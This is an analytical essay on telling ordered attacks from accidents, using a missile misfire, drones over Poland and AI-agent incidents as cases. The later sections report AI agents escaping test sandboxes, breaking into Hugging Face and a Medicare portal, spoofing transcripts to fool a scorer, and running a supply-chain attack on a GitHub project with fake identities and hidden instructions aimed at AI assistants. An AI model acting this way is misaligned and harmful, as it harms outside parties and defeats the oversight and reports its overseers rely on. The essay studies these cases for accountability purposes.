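Pakistan rejected the finding the next day. It said that India could not hide systemic weaknesses behind individual error, and again demanded a joint investigation. Pakistan was accusing India of carelessness, not of ordering the launch. The complaint was fair, because blaming a technical fault or a mistake by three officers leaves out the people who designed the safeguards.

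Dismissing subordinates is usually weak evidence, but the Indian dismissals are somewhat stronger because one of the officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his in court. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the government opposed him in the Delhi High Court, where its lawyer said that India had "stood embarrassed before the international community". If Sharma's superiors had secretly ordered the launch and he knew it, he would have had a strong reason to tell the judges. A government hiding such an order would do better to promote the officers who carried it out, or to punish someone who knew nothing about it.

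So a government's punishment is most valuable as evidence when the accused were close enough to the act to know of any order and can challenge the punishment in a court that the government does not control.

India never agreed to the joint investigation. The launch records would have helped Pakistan check India's account, but Pakistan might also have learned from them how to defeat a missile that India still relied on. India therefore had good reason to refuse even if the launch was an accident, and its refusal is weak evidence that the launch was deliberate. India could have offered something narrower, such as the route stored in the missile or an inspection by experts from a third country. Such an offer would have been convincing, because a government that had launched the missile deliberately would have been afraid to make it.

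### More than thirty drones

The drones entered Poland during a large Russian air attack on Ukraine. The Polish authorities first counted 19 crossings and then 21. Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026) reports that military prosecutors eventually traced more than 30 drones to 27 places in Poland. The first crossed the border at about 11.30 p.m. and the last at about 6.30 the next morning.

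Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three of the Russian drones over Poland, and nobody was hurt. Liang (2025), in *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*, identifies the drones as probable Gerberas. The Gerbera is a Russian derivative of an Iranian attack drone, and it can carry explosives or fly empty as a decoy to make defenders waste ammunition.

Russia's military said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland. Russian officials also suggested that the drones could not have flown that far. But the BBC's *Accidental or deliberate?* noted that Russia did not explicitly deny that its drones had crossed the border.

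Belarus was more forthcoming than Russia. The chief of its general staff, Pavel Muraveiko, said the drones had lost their way because of jamming, which blocks or falsifies the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. He said his forces had shot some of them down and had warned Poland and Lithuania. In effect, Belarus made the malfunction claim for its ally. This helped Russia by creating doubt about whether the incursion was deliberate, without Russia having to concede anything.

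Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine called the incursion a deliberate and coordinated strike. Ukraine's military intelligence agency told Reuters (2025) that Russia wanted to test NATO's response and make its members tired of supporting Ukraine. President Donald Trump said the incursion "could have been a mistake". Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that he wished it had been, but "it wasn't. And we know it." The Kyiv Independent reported that the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, wanted more facts first.

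Intelligence officials disagreed too. About a week after the incursion, Lillis, Khurshudyan and Bertrand spoke to a dozen senior American and Western officials for *Intel officials are split on whether Russia deliberately flew drones into Poland*. A senior American military official put the odds of a deliberate crossing at "50-50". A senior Western intelligence official leaned towards thinking it was an accident, while another American military official and a congressional official thought it looked intentional.

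### Weighing the evidence about the drones

Kurt Volker, a former American ambassador to NATO, argued on the radio programme Morning Edition that so many drones could not have gone so far into Poland unless Russia meant them to (Michigan Public, 2025). The argument is very strong if drones go astray independently. If each drone in an attack of 800 had one chance in a thousand of straying into Poland, fewer than one would do so on average, and the chance that 20 or more would is below one in a billion billion.

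But drones do not go astray independently. Officials told Lillis and colleagues that Russia often programs them in bulk, so 20 drones that encounter the same jamming may all respond in the same way, which would make their straying a single accident. Copies of a single AI model could fail together for the same reason, so a victim should not count each copy's attack as separate evidence of intent.

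If a shared fault sent the drones into Poland, it is still unclear why this happened on that night. Ukraine regularly jams Russian drones, and Russia had launched at least four attacks of more than 400 drones and missiles in the preceding weeks. Yet a senior Ukrainian official said that he had "never witnessed such huge deviations" in over three years of war. Ukraine had an interest in NATO taking the incursion seriously, but Poland would hardly have missed an earlier wave of this size. The number of drones is therefore evidence that the incursion was ordered, though much weaker evidence than Volker suggested.

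According to early reports, the drones took off from Belarus. The prosecutors concluded that they had started from the Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod regions of Russia and from occupied Ukraine, and that several had crossed Belarus on the way. This makes the accident theory slightly more plausible, because drones launched from those places could have been part of the attack on Ukraine and been jammed there.

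The Western intelligence official who leaned towards an accident said that the flight pattern looked like that of lost drones trying to regain a satellite signal. Russia could have staged this by programming the drones to wander. The routes stored inside them would have been harder to fake, because Russia could not change them after the drones came down in Poland. A destination in Ukraine would favour an accident, and one in Poland would come close to proving that the incursion was ordered, although a planner who expected the Poles to recover the drones could have loaded misleading routes beforehand.

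At least some drones came down because they ran out of fuel, according to Rzeczpospolita. That could happen to a lost drone or to a decoy sent to occupy Polish radar operators for as long as possible. Russia's representative told the UN Security Council that the drones it used that night could fly no more than 700 kilometres. One reached Mniszków in central Poland, roughly 800 kilometres from the nearest edge of the Bryansk region. Either the figure was wrong or somebody had given some of the drones extra fuel. Extra fuel would suggest planning, but perhaps only for a long, winding route to western Ukraine.

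Most of the drones that entered Poland were unarmed, which is consistent with both a deliberate test and an accident. A government that wanted to test Polish defences without killing anyone would choose decoys, but decoys are also the drones most likely to get lost. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, cited a Russian specialist who said that Russia's armed drones have antennas good enough to overcome Ukrainian jamming and that the cheap decoys do not. A large number of armed drones would have been more informative, because jamming should have affected them less and a cautious planner would have left them out.

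Investigators found Polish SIM cards in some of the drones. These cards let a drone report its position over the mobile phone network. Euromaidan Press' *SIM cards in downed drones expose Russia’s months-long plan to target Poland* (2025) reports that Russian drones carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards months before the incursion, and treats the cards as preparation for it.

That reading may go too far, since a Polish SIM card might also have been useful near the border or, through roaming, inside Ukraine. But the cards suggest that somebody expected drones to come within reach of Polish phone masts. They are better evidence that somebody accepted the risk of drones entering Poland than that somebody ordered them there. Polish phone companies may have records of when somebody bought and used the cards, which Russia cannot alter.

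Russia and Belarus were about to begin Zapad, a large military exercise, when the drones entered Poland. The Spectator's *Why is Putin probing Poland with drones?* (2025) argues that a provocation just before the exercise would have made little sense, and mentions reports that Russian bombers turned back without firing after the drones had crossed the border. If the reports are true, the incursion may have surprised the commanders. Norway's foreign minister, however, saw the same period of tension as a natural time for Russia to probe NATO. The timing fits both a deliberate and an unintended incursion, so it does little to decide between them.

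The incursion's length, seven hours, may be more revealing. Small propeller drones probably cannot fly that long, so the last ones to cross likely took off after the first had entered Poland. If Russian commanders knew about the early crossings and kept launching drones along the same routes, they at least accepted the later ones. Nobody has publicly shown what they knew that night.

Belarus told Poland that stray drones were coming. That warning and the cheap navigation equipment were the Western intelligence official's main reasons for thinking the incursion an accident. A warning would undermine a test of how quickly the defenders notice an intruder. But it may also have been part of the disguise, and Bendett raised the possibility that the incursion was "intentional to make it look unintentional". Belarus need not have known about any such plan. Like the Soviet ambassador in 1965, it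 could have passed on a false explanation that it believed.

The likelihood ratios below are illustrative guesses that show how these judgments combine. A ratio above one favours an order over an accident, where "accident" again covers everything that nobody ordered.

| Evidence | Ratio, order to accident | Could Russia have staged it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and distance | 4 | It had no reason to, because this looks guilty |
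| Polish SIM cards | 3 | It had no reason to |
| Fuel, type of drone and timing | 1 | Yes, by choosing what to send and when |
| Wandering flight | 1/3 | Yes, by programming it |
| Belarusian warning | 1/2 | Yes, with or without Belarus's knowledge |

The ratios multiply to two, so someone who began undecided would end up 67% confident that there was an order. An analyst who thinks Russia staged the wandering and the warning would ignore both and reach 92%. An analyst who accepts both but thinks the SIM cards had an innocent use would reach 40%. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about the same drones as widely as the officials did, and more debris of the same kind would not bring them closer to agreement.

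### What the Polish inquiry found

The official investigation lasted more than a year. European Pravda's *Poland awaits findings on drones that entered country in September 2025* (2026) reported in March that investigators were still waiting for experts to confirm the type and number of drones and how many had been armed. The same month, the defence ministry told parliament that its detailed analysis was classified. Deputy minister Bejda (2026), who signed the reply, added that a parliamentary committee had heard the analysis in a closed session two weeks after the incursion.

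Prosecutors closed the case in October 2026 because they could not establish who had personally ordered and directed the flights. This does not mean that they thought the incursion was an accident. Puzio (2026), in *Umorzone śledztwo w sprawie rosyjskich dronów*, reports that they also found Polish soldiers had acted lawfully in firing on the drones.

The part of the file that covers intent is classified. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators lean towards the view that the drones were ordered into Poland to test Polish procedures and to make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. This is the best indication so far of an official view, but it comes from unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Poland may be right to say that it knows the intent. Like Washington when it accused Moscow over a nuclear test in 1987, it has chosen to protect its methods instead of proving its case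 in public.

Secrecy is just as common after accidents that nobody disputes. That same night, a Dutch F-35 fired a missile at a drone and destroyed a house in the Polish village of Wyryki, according to Rzeczpospolita. Although the pilot was an ally and the wreckage was on Polish soil, prosecutors closed that case as well and sealed the file, so the public will not learn whether a person or the equipment failed. Since even an ally's accident can be kept secret, a rival's refusal to open its records is weak evidence of guilt.

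### How India and Russia behaved afterwards

India admitted the launch within two days, expressed regret and punished its own officers. Russia never clearly acknowledged the drones, expressed no regret, announced no inquiry and, as far as is known, disciplined nobody. It offered to discuss the matter with the Polish defence ministry, but that was worth much less than an offer of flight plans or launch orders, which could have incriminated it.

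The contrast is less useful as evidence than it seems. Russia was at war with Ukraine, which Poland arms, and would have been unlikely to apologise to Poland even if the drones had got lost. India was at peace with Pakistan and had strong reasons to calm it. A government's habits and circumstances affect how it responds to an accusation, so the best comparison is with how the same government responds when it is known to be innocent, but such cases are hard to find for Russia.

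Later events may be more informative than a government's explanation. India's missile was a single event, but a year later the Indian Army misfired three anti-aircraft missiles during an exercise, and one fell on an Indian village without hurting anyone. This suggests that India's armed forces do have such accidents.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that the Russian incursion into Poland was not isolated and that such violations were becoming more frequent, according to LaPresse (2025). A Russian drone entered Romania on 13 September, and the Romanian defence ministry counted it as the eleventh such incident there, Liang reports. Three Russian fighter jets also spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace that month.

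Repeated crossings are good evidence against an honest accident, because a government that regrets the first will usually try to prevent the next. They are much weaker evidence that the government ordered them, because one that doesn't care where its drones end up will also keep losing them. The fighter jets, however, had pilots who could see where they were and turn round, so their flight makes it more plausible that Russia was probing NATO in other ways too.

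Ukraine's drones show that repeated crossings can happen without hostile intent. In March and May 2026, several Ukrainian or suspected Ukrainian drones strayed into the Baltic states and Finland during attacks on Russian targets. Ukraine had nothing to gain by attacking countries that support it. Jamming reportedly caused the crossings in Latvia, where three drones contributed to a political crisis that ended in the prime minister's resignation. These cases raise the estimated rate of accidental drone crossings near the war, though none involved close to 20 drones at once.

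### Reckless either way

European Pravda's *Rutte refuses to clearly assess Russia's drone attack on Poland* (2025) reports that a journalist asked Rutte on the day of the incursion whether it had been an attack or an error. He said that the assessment was continuing, but that the flights were "absolutely reckless" whether or not they were intentional.

Recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without good reason. Russia knew that Ukraine jammed its drones and that earlier ones had ended up in neighbouring countries. It evidently also knew that its decoys had cheap navigation equipment. It therefore chose to take a risk when it sent large numbers of them towards Ukraine's western border, even if no one intended them to enter Poland. NATO could accuse Russia of recklessness without knowing what any Russian commander had ordered that night. Russia could reply that nothing in its experience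 suggested that 20 or 30 drones would stray together, but it would then have to explain what it had done to keep them out of Poland. Arguing about those precautions is more useful to the victim than arguing about secret intentions.

The senior Western intelligence official leaned towards an accident but still thought the Kremlin's tolerance for risk had changed. Officials who disagreed about whether there had been an order could therefore agree that Russia had become more dangerous.

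This helped NATO act quickly. Two days after the incursion, Rutte announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defences along the alliance's eastern border with forces from countries including Denmark, France, Britain and Germany. The Star's *NATO launches 'Eastern Sentry' to bolster eastern flank after Russian drone incursion* (2025) reports that NATO was still assessing Russia's intent at the time. Doubt about intent can slow an alliance that needs its members' agreement, but the members did not have to resolve it here because better air defences stop stray drones as well as those sent deliberately.

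The same approach limits how a victim can respond. Rubio said that a deliberate incursion would be "highly escalatory", which implies that proof of an order would have called for a stronger response. If Russia sent the drones on purpose, it learned how NATO reacts and faced only the response NATO was willing to give to an accident.

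## The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026

AI agents that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said that the agents' actions were unintended, and in July 2026 it let outside researchers read their reasoning. Neither India nor Russia offered anyone similar access to its records, and Polish investigators had the wreckage of the Russian drones but not the orders behind them.

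OpenAI is not a state and broke no agreement between states, so its statement was not strictly a malfunction claim. But like a state making such a claim, it had to show that nobody had decided on the harmful act its machines committed. The records also document such an accident from the inside in unusual detail.

### From an unknown attacker to an admission

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was a very persistent research model that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking and ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

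Many of the 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for a way around them and found one in Artifactory, a service that supplied the sandboxes with software packages. They used it to reach the internet and to leave each other messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets.

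On 10 July one agent found valid Hugging Face credentials left exposed in a public dataset. The next day it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal its secrets. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its server processes and copied four private code repositories.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but did not know which model had powered it or who was responsible. It had reported the attack to the police. It thought the attacker had used either a commercial model tricked into misbehaving or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, and both implied that someone had attacked deliberately.

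OpenAI also did not know at first that its agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert pointed its security staff to unusual activity inside OpenAI's network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They warned Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July.

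This sequence is moderately good evidence of an accident. A company that had ordered the attack could easily have sent the innocent inquiry of 17 July, but it would have been less willing to show Hugging Face the stolen credentials three days later, when Hugging Face had not publicly named a suspect. However, Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence, so it might soon have identified the company anyway. Similarly, Pakistan already had the wreckage when India admitted firing its missile.

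Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 29 July. OpenAI described the incident at a security conference on 5 August and released a technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside review by Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which studies the risks of AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory.

### Evidence against an order

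Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that it would fail the task if it used any other approach. If somebody at OpenAI had wanted the agents to hack Hugging Face, the simplest method would have been to tell them to do it, but these instructions discouraged it.

OpenAI's report does not include the prompt. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) called this an omission and noted that companies can rewrite ExploitGym's standard prompts. OpenAI did not answer her question about it. Publishing the prompt would have been helpful, but anyone could forge such a short text.

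The agents' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, is better evidence because it repeatedly refers to their instructions. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues checked between 10 and 30 transcripts on this point and found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. Anyone falsifying the record to hide an order would have had to make the reasoning of hundreds of agents consistent with instructions they never received.

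A model's chain of thought does not always reveal why it acts. The agents' chains of thought are good evidence against a written order, because the agents would have had to read it and would probably have mentioned it. They are weaker evidence against a purpose that somebody had trained into the model, and the outside review did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

An order could also have reached the agents through the message board, where they took assignments from each other. One agent pointed out that anybody could post there under any name, so an OpenAI employee could in principle have posed as an agent. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The remainder could still be as many as 3,500 messages, and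 an order could be among them.

The reviewers could see where the idea of attacking Hugging Face came from. On 9 July an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 noticed that the site held a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test, and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. A second agent took up the request and found some the next day. The agents' own reasoning explains each step, so a secret order would add little to the explanation.

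The agents' motive is even harder to reconcile with an order. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues think most had a different aim, because within hours of finding the message board the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags they had not earned, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts.

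As far as the reviewers could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that read transcripts, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags. They broke into another company to learn about a check that did not exist. Nobody at OpenAI had any reason to order that, because anyone there who wanted to know how the scorer worked could have asked a colleague. The motive makes sense only from the agents' position and rests on a mistake OpenAI would not have made, which makes it some of the best evidence of an accident in any of these cases.

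In the example of the invented port, the victim could look for the same link between the agent's task and its target. If the exercise had nothing to do with shipping, the accused government would have to explain why the agent targeted the cranes. The test could fail, because a planner could choose an exercise that gave the agent a reason to access the real target.

The record of the agents' actions is less useful for judging intent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result. This caution is consistent with an agent exploring its surroundings, but also with a spy trying to avoid notice.

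The agents also falsified some of the records. To deceive the scorer, they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These were small, obvious trials, such as a command that should have printed "REAL" but instead printed "SPOOFTEST", but the researchers could not rule out subtler cases. A government could therefore blame an agent for a suspicious gap in its logs as well as for the attack, and the claim might be true.

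### Who controlled the evidence

Apart from the traces on Hugging Face's side, nearly everything that bears on intent came from OpenAI.

| Evidence | Who held it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of the intrusion | Hugging Face and outside services | They show what the agents did but not why |
| Task instructions | OpenAI | OpenAI did not publish the prompt |
| Agents' reasoning | OpenAI, which shared about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI supplied the data, and some transcripts were incomplete |
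| Messages between agents | OpenAI, which shared about 1.2 million entries | Anybody with access could have used a false name |
| The main model | OpenAI | The reviewers could not question it |

The reviewers took no payment and worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their last visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. This was an improvement because a fixed rule left OpenAI less freedom to omit awkward material. The reviewers could then compare the messages with the transcripts, so a forger would have had to make the two agree.

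OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. It withheld some details of how it had trained and used the research model and how the agents' sandboxes reset themselves. The reviewers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they had marked. They had no access to the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers didn't either. The company had stopped running the model on 25 July, a sensible precaution that also made it impossible to replay the break-ins.

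The reviewers could not read everything themselves because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers acknowledged that they could not rule out that it had lied to them. When Hugging Face did its own investigation, the commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack because their safety filters did not distinguish investigators from hackers, so it used a freely downloadable model instead. A victim state could easily face both difficulties, particularly if the best models for reading the evidence came from the country it was accusing.

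OpenAI and the reviewers had agreed on seven questions, none of which was whether a person had wanted the attack. The closest was what instructions the agents had received. The reviewers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers about how the agents had behaved. They did not set out to check OpenAI's account of its own investigation, and nearly all their data came from 7 July or later. Their work makes a written order very unlikely, but they were not looking for a guilty employee.

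The review was also narrower than the kind of investigation METR had already called for. According to The Decoder, METR wanted outsiders to look for the root causes of such incidents, ideally with experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Forlini criticised the extent of OpenAI's disclosure and found its report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from the company's systems.

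OpenAI's embarrassment deserves slightly less weight as evidence than the Indian Air Force's, because a story about how capable its models are could also help it commercially. But the report contains admissions about OpenAI's own staff that offer no such commercial benefit.

### Warnings before the attack

Those admissions make it hard to call the incident a pure accident. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July investigators discovered that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and just after midnight agents were on the internet again.

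OpenAI says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the message board at the time. It accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It calculates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Of the four explanations for the invented port, carelessness fits OpenAI's case best, with an element of tolerated risk. Some of OpenAI's staff knew that agents in this test had attacked the company's own systems, and the company ran the test again two days later, after trying to close the gap. A military unit with the same history would struggle to argue that it had behaved as a reasonable state would, even if it could prove that nobody had ordered an attack.

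A government that runs similar tests would also find it harder now to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an escape. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported in September that AI laboratories could no longer guarantee that their agents would stay inside test environments.

### The Medicare portal

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to search its older records and discover that another agent had broken into an Australian government website in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

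OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Like the agents in the July tests, it lacked the usual safeguards. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), it got the portal's server to carry out its instructions and retrieved both public and non-public data.

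OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It told Australia four weeks later, in an email to an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message the next afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

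By the time the government announced the breach on 24 September, it was blaming OpenAI mostly for the delay. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that the company had taken "way too long". He raised his "extreme concern" with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner.

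Albanese called the incident a hack, which leaves open whether a person intended it. His government's response suggests it accepted that the breach was an accident. It formed a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and treated the case as a reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". These measures target companies that cannot control their agents, and would make little sense as a response to deliberate espionage.

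Australia had reasonable grounds for accepting this, although it had seen much less than the reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had reported itself, and neither side found evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal records. The company also had no obvious use for the data. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal is meant to provide health statistics to anonymous visitors.

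Albanese said that the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI's public statement did not confirm this, but its original email had already admitted that the model had created "a small test file" there.

Australia had quickly accepted OpenAI's explanation in July as well. Three days after the company's admission, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, attributed the Hugging Face break-in to "recent testing conducted by OpenAI". The outside review was still a month away, and the agency did not yet know that another OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government system.

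If a rival state's agent had entered the portal and that state had sent the same email, explaining that it had only asked a question about medical spending, Australia would not have trusted it as it trusted OpenAI. Intelligence services collect information about other countries' governments, and an innocent research question would be a convenient way to start. To Australia, an agent that fails to enter one agency and moves on to the next looks much like a spy looking for a way in. Australia's belief that the entry was an accident therefore depended heavily on who OpenAI was and what it could gain.

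It is unclear whether Australia also raised American responsibility with Washington. The legal argument would have been difficult, because OpenAI is a private company and Australia would have needed evidence that an American agency had directed the agent. Australia might also have argued, as Britain did against Albania, that the American government knew of the danger and failed to warn of it, but it would have had to show what Washington knew. The case would be much less clear if the agent had belonged to a company testing hacking tools for the American military.

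Domestic law offers another route. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore has examined how Australia's criminal and privacy laws might apply when AI is involved in unauthorised access to data. A criminal prosecution could easily run into the same accountability gap, since a court might have to find a person who intended the access. The government's planned penalties could avoid this problem if they punished the company for failing to control its agent.

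### What the victims could have learned alone

Hugging Face worked out without help how the attacker had got in, what it had taken, and that software had made the moment-to-moment decisions. According to its July reconstruction, Hugging Face pieced together the sequence partly from logs that the agent had left on a code sandbox, where Hugging Face could access them. It also had the OpenAI server name, which could have led to a technical attribution.

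None of this evidence could show whether the break-in was deliberate. The stolen files included private data from tests of hacking ability, which might have suggested that the intruder was taking such a test, but a rival laboratory or an ordinary thief could have wanted the same files. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events and still had the wrong kind of attacker in mind, because it had no reason to suspect an accident until OpenAI called.

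Services Australia was in a worse position because it apparently noticed nothing for 84 days, and then needed five more to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had described to it. Without OpenAI's disclosure, it would have had no incident to explain. If investigators had later found the agent's test file on the server, they would have had to guess what task the agent had been given, which only OpenAI could tell them.

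In both cases the victim could establish what had happened and perhaps whose machine had done it, but the accused held all the records of the instructions, the reasoning and the earlier warnings. When an outside company provides the model, it can sometimes supply such records. Here the company that made the model also ran it, as a military with its own model would.

### What a secret programme could open

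A government accused of the attack on the port would probably be happy to show its written instructions and the network rules for the exercise, because they reveal little about its abilities. But these records are also the easiest to forge.

The agents' transcripts would be far more convincing, but they would contain the unit's methods and any unknown software flaws its agents had found. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to the software's maker so that it could fix them. A cyber unit that did the same would lose flaws it could exploit itself. Even OpenAI, which had only commercial secrets to protect and had invited the reviewers itself, withheld details of how it had trained its model. Refusing to open the transcripts would therefore be weak evidence of guilt, as India's refusal of a joint investigation was.

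OpenAI's account is believable partly because it includes the alert that staff did not act on and the decision to restart the tests. If a state made similar admissions, they could support a claim for compensation by showing that it had not taken reasonable care. An innocent government may therefore have to choose between looking as if it ordered the attack and giving evidence of its own negligence. Some would stay silent, which makes it harder to infer guilt from a government's silence.

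A narrower inspection might be acceptable. The victim could use its own logs to pick some of the agent's actions, without publishing the full list, and ask to see the reasoning that led to each one. Inspectors from a third country could read those passages at the unit's offices and report only whether they showed a human order. The government would have to deposit a digital fingerprint of all its transcripts before it learned which actions the victim had chosen, so that it could not write the reasoning afterwards. The fingerprint would not reveal what the transcripts said, but it would expose any later change to them.

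An honest government could still fail part of such an inspection. OpenAI's transcripts did not record the time of each action, and most had small gaps. The inspectors would have to decide beforehand how many missing passages to accept, and a guilty government would try to hide its order to the AI among them.

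## The UK government test in which a model attacked a real software project

Nobody could repeat the break-ins at Hugging Face under controlled conditions because OpenAI had stopped running its research model. But researchers did repeat the most serious attack from the July 2026 tests at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so the law of state responsibility would almost certainly treat its conduct as the state's.

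### How the agent found its target

AISI was measuring how well seven AI models could hack. Each agent had to break into a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, and capture a flag, as in OpenAI's test. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reprints the agents' standing instructions, which were generic. They told each agent that it was a security expert in a competition and should try other methods if the first one failed. The task named three connected networks and put a few machines off limits, but did not mention anyone outside the range. AISI admits that it did not tell the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people. It had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told this.

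One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, could not find a way into the network. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words that matched the theme of the exercise and found a stranger's small project. It reasoned that computers in the range might use the project's software, in which case it could reach them by planting malicious code in the project, a method called a supply-chain attack. The project had nothing to do with the exercise.

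GitHub suspended the agent's first two accounts, but the third worked. The agent used it to ask the project's maintainer, in a false bug report, to run a harmful script. The report also contained hidden instructions for any AI assistant the maintainer might use. The agent then submitted a malicious change to the code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name.

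The maintainer refused the change, so the malicious code never entered the project. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, because preventing it depended on people being alert rather than on any technical barrier.

The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI noticed it only on the morning of 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. So a government body can go three days without noticing that its agent is attacking outsiders. The cyber unit in the invented port case could cite this to explain why it did nothing for four days, but a closed port would have been in the news by the first morning.

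Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. AISI's setup was partly to blame, because in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going out of bounds. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed.

### Why an order is unlikely

The published instructions contain no order to attack the project, but AISI could have left one out. Better evidence comes from Anthropic. The two organisations agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. Anthropic had a commercial reason to point out any human order to attack, because such an order would have shifted the blame from its model to AISI.

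Anthropic instead blamed its model. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the model's actions as beyond the evaluation's intended scope. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

A government that makes a malfunction claim would be much more believable if a supplier with the opposite interest had read the same records.

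### How a replay works

A replay has five steps:

1. Restore the model. Investigators need the exact version that caused the incident, with the same settings and with its filters on or off as before.
2. Restore the task and what the model knew at the chosen moment. AISI's agents worked for so long that they periodically replaced their full history with a written summary. The researchers restarted the models from such a summary, made just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code.
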